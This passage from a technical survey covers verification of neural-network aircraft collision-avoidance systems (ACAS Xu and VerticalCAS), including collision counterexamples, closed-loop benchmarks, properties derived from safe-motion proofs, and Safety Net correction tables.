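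6. **Replay.** It flies the encounter again with the original networks and no rounding. If the collision disappears, it makes the grid finer and searches again.

The search usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration (seconds) | Final distance (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
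| Slow ownship, intruder from the left | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309 |
| Fast intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 254 |
| Fast ownship, τ counting down from 75 | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 498.5 |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | about 159 | under 500 |

The encounter with the intruder behind is the most worrying. If neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart. But the system issued 47 weak right advisories in a row, then several stronger ones, which steered the ownship back into the intruder's path.

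In the encounter with the intruder from the left, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix the problem. Stronger advice might also work. Based on the geometry, an immediate strong right turn, held throughout, would have kept the ownship more than 2,000 feet from the intruder's path, but the network mostly advised weak right.

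With the slower intruder, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π, which both mean directly behind. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input probably caused the collision. An open-loop requirement that both values produce the same scores would target this fault.

The collision with the fast ownship is less certain. Bak and Tran list the sixth value of τ as 50 seconds, and the networks in their record of the encounter switch accordingly, but other descriptions of the networks give 40. With a value of 40, a neighbouring network would have given the advice for ten seconds of the encounter. The aircraft were only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so a slightly different turn could have avoided the collision. The other three encounters are unaffected because τ = 0 throughout.

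Random simulation finds few such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million same-altitude encounters, and an average of 0.07 per batch when τ counted down. Across 150 million simulations, the fastest ownship in any same-altitude collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

The method also proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. That result doesn't apply to the original networks, and it presumably relies on the same list of τ values.

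These collisions show that the ten properties are not an adequate safety specification. None of the ten applies at any point in the first three encounters in the table. The ownship flies too slowly for properties 1 to 4, and the other six concern different networks, headings or speeds. Networks could satisfy all ten and still give the same advice in those encounters.

Joining the ten properties into one formula would miss the same encounters, so the collisions are not evidence against splitting itself. Bak and Tran also split their problem, into over a million cases, and this was sound because the cases together cover every possible collision. They don't report what the table would have advised, so their results don't show that the networks copied it badly.

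### Splitting by encounter

A closed-loop requirement can also be split into parts. "No encounter ends in a collision" applies to every possible starting state, so one can divide the starting states into groups and prove the requirement for each group separately. Together, the proofs establish the full requirement if the groups cover every starting state. Each proof has to follow the aircraft through every switch between networks, so nobody has to work out afterwards how separate advisories combine.

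In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues define ten closed-loop properties for aircraft at the same altitude. Each describes one encounter on a collision course, such as a faster intruder directly behind or two aircraft meeting head-on. The speeds and headings are fixed, but the ownship's starting position can vary by 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards or backwards. In nine of the ten, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because aircraft flying in opposite directions are usually at least 1,000 feet apart in altitude.

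Two verification tools proved all ten properties. nnenum took an average of 172 seconds for each, and NNV took about 39 hours. At every step, the tools compute the set of positions the aircraft could have reached and the advisories possible there. They have to track which advisory belongs to which set. With two possible advisories at each step, tracking them this way leaves 512 sets after ten steps, while trying every combination would produce 781,250.

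Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that the ten properties are not meant to cover every situation. Because each property fixes both speeds, together they cover zero volume in the space of possible starting states. The collisions Bak and Tran found happened at other speeds, so they don't contradict the properties. The system also differs slightly, issuing an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

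*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes eight benchmarks, T1 to T8, that vary more and more of the starting conditions. T1 varies only the intruder's starting position, while T8 also varies the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. They are steps towards a full proof rather than parts of one, so proving the first seven would not prove T8.

With both aircraft at the same altitude, a million simulations of each of the eight benchmarks produced collisions in every benchmark, so none of them holds for the prototype networks under that condition. The collision rate was 0.23 percent for T1 and 0.0008 percent, or eight collisions, for T8. (The captions describe these numbers as collisions per million, but a million simulations can't produce 0.23 collisions.) When the intruder held a constant turn instead of flying straight, the rate for T8 rose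 to between 0.04 and 0.06 percent. With τ above 25 seconds, six of the eight benchmarks produced no collisions, which makes those six more useful targets for a proof.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes an attempt to cover every possible starting state in a narrower problem. The aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The ownship first detects the intruder 8,000 feet away, so the intruder starts on a circle of that radius around the ownship. The researchers divided the circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 sets of starting states.

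For each group, the program computes a box that contains every position the aircraft could reach in the next second, including the moments between advisories. It passes the box through the active network to find every advisory that might follow, then continues from each one. The boxes are somewhat too large, so they may touch the collision zone even when no real flight does. When a box touches the zone, the program splits the group into eight smaller ones and tries again, up to twice.

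After about 12 days, this analysis had proved 90.3 percent of the starts safe. For intruders ahead and to one side, the figure was only about 75 percent. The unproved starts may be safe or unsafe, because a box that is too large can't show that a collision happens.

The partial result is still usable because each proof holds for its own group of encounters, regardless of the others. The researchers suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an unproved group. The ten open-loop properties don't allow this, because a proof of property 3, for example, doesn't identify any encounter that ends safely.

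*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, uses separate tools for the two kinds of analysis. At each step, nnenum finds the advisories that a network could issue, and then another program, Verse, computes where the aircraft could go. Verse learns from simulations how sensitive the motion is to small changes, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

### Deriving properties from the aircraft's motion

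Engineers can first work out which advisories are safe in each situation and then prove that the network issues only those, instead of checking the network and the motion together. This approach supplies part 4 of the induction first and uses it to write part 3.

*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) does this for VerticalCAS, a simplified system that advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Here τ is the time until the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and a collision also requires them to be within 100 feet vertically.

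The derivation begins with the path of an aircraft that follows one advisory. Suppose it is climbing at v feet per second and the advisory calls for at least w, with acceleration a. Until it reaches w, its height gain after t seconds is

vt + at²/2

and from then on it is

wt − (w − v)²/(2a)

For example, an aircraft in level flight that has to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, accelerates at about 8 feet per second squared. It gains about 86 feet in five seconds and 211 feet in ten. If a level intruder starts at the same height, the climb is safe with ten seconds to go but not with five.

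The networks don't receive the horizontal closing speed, so their inputs don't show how long the aircraft will remain close. Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate horizontally again. The ownship must therefore be clear of the intruder's height from τ onwards.

This test is too strict because the system can change its advice later. Julian and colleagues therefore check whether an advisory is safeable, meaning that the ownship can follow it for one second and then avoid a collision by switching to the strongest available advisory in either the same or the opposite direction.

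The network must issue a safeable advisory whenever one exists. This property protects every encounter that starts in a safeable situation.

Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, so the researchers replaced the curved boundaries with straight lines, placed so that the unsafe regions could only grow. They divided climb rates into 100 ranges and cut the regions into narrow slices of τ. This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours to run. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them (9.4 percent), about two thirds of which concerned COC.

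Some counterexamples reveal real faults, such as advising COC when a collision is imminent. Many others arise because the property is too strict. In some situations, the region where climbing is safeable meets the region where descending is safeable at a single point. To satisfy the property, the network must switch advisories exactly at that point, which a trained network almost never does. Julian and colleagues were exploring a weaker version of the property that checks only situations with at least two safeable advisories.

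The derivation allows the 42,032 small queries to jointly establish collision avoidance, which the ten ACAS Xu properties do not. If every answer had been UNSAT, the slices would have covered all the dangerous regions, and the argument about motion would then have guaranteed collision avoidance under the model's assumptions. But the induction needs every query to succeed, because a single unsafe advisory can take the aircraft into a situation where it can no longer avoid a collision.

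Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a general version of this idea called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that allows several actions in each situation, and an existing proof that every choice the rule allows is safe, however long the system runs. The proof uses a logic that can describe both a program's decisions and continuous motion.

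Their main example is a car following another car. Here is a simplified version with round numbers. The gap is p metres, the car is closing it at v metres per second, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It can still avoid a crash if

v² < 10p

This is the invariant. Once a second, the network chooses an acceleration a, with negative values for braking. While the car is still closing the gap, the choice is acceptable if the invariant will hold a second later, which gives the property:

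if v² < 10p, then (v + a)² < 10(p − v − a/2)

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second with a gap of 21 metres, the car may keep its speed, because 100 is less than 110. With a gap of 19 metres, it must brake, because 100 is not less than 90. Full braking always satisfies the property, so the network has at least one acceptable output in every situation.

VerSAILLE derives such properties from the envelope and its proof. A verifier then searches for an input that satisfies the invariant but makes the network act outside the envelope, which doesn't require simulating the motion. If no such input exists (UNSAT), the original proof already covers every action the network takes. Teuber and colleagues prove that the safety guarantee then holds for the network with no time limit.

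These properties are hard to verify because they contain squares and products, which most network verifiers can't handle, and complicated combinations of "and" and "or". A second method, Mosaic, replaces the squares and products with linear approximations and divides the inputs into pieces that an ordinary verifier can check. If the verifier finds a possible violation, an exact solver tests whether it is also a violation of the original property. For collision avoidance, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, while simply expanding the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion.

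Teuber and colleagues applied this to eight VerticalCAS networks, leaving out the one for a previous advisory of COC. They considered only intruders in level flight and ignored any COC advisories the networks issued. The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, a network issued a climb advisory and then immediately reversed it to a descent, and the aircraft collided six seconds later.

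The two successful proofs don't show that any complete system is safe. When the advisory changes, another network takes over, and it may be one of the six that failed. The two networks that passed also failed a less thorough check with climbing or descending intruders. Still, these failures are easier to interpret than violations of the ten ACAS Xu properties, because each one is a situation where the network deviated from a rule that has been proved safe.

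### Correcting the network in flight

Safety Nets, which store corrections for a network's known mistakes, avoid the need for a network that is right everywhere. In their 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues built one for a simplified horizontal system and one for a vertical system:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
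| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A less accurate network needs a larger correction table, and therefore more storage, but the combined system reproduces the original table just as faithfully. The correction table takes up over 99 percent of the vertical system's memory, though Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

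The requirement is split into one check per table entry. The checks cover every entry in a finite table, so combining their results requires no argument about how the aircraft move. The system first rounds inputs that fall between entries to the nearest entry, so it gives the original table's advice for that entry.

Covering the full range in the ACAS Xu standard at similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion entries per network, more than 20,000 times as many as in the simplified horizontal system. Christensen and colleagues present their sizes as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate for a certified product.

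Agreement with the table doesn't show that the table keeps aircraft apart, which is a separate closed-loop problem. Because the system rounds every input to a finite grid, a backward search like Bak and Tran's, run on the Safety Net instead of the original networks, could in principle determine whether aircraft stay apart.
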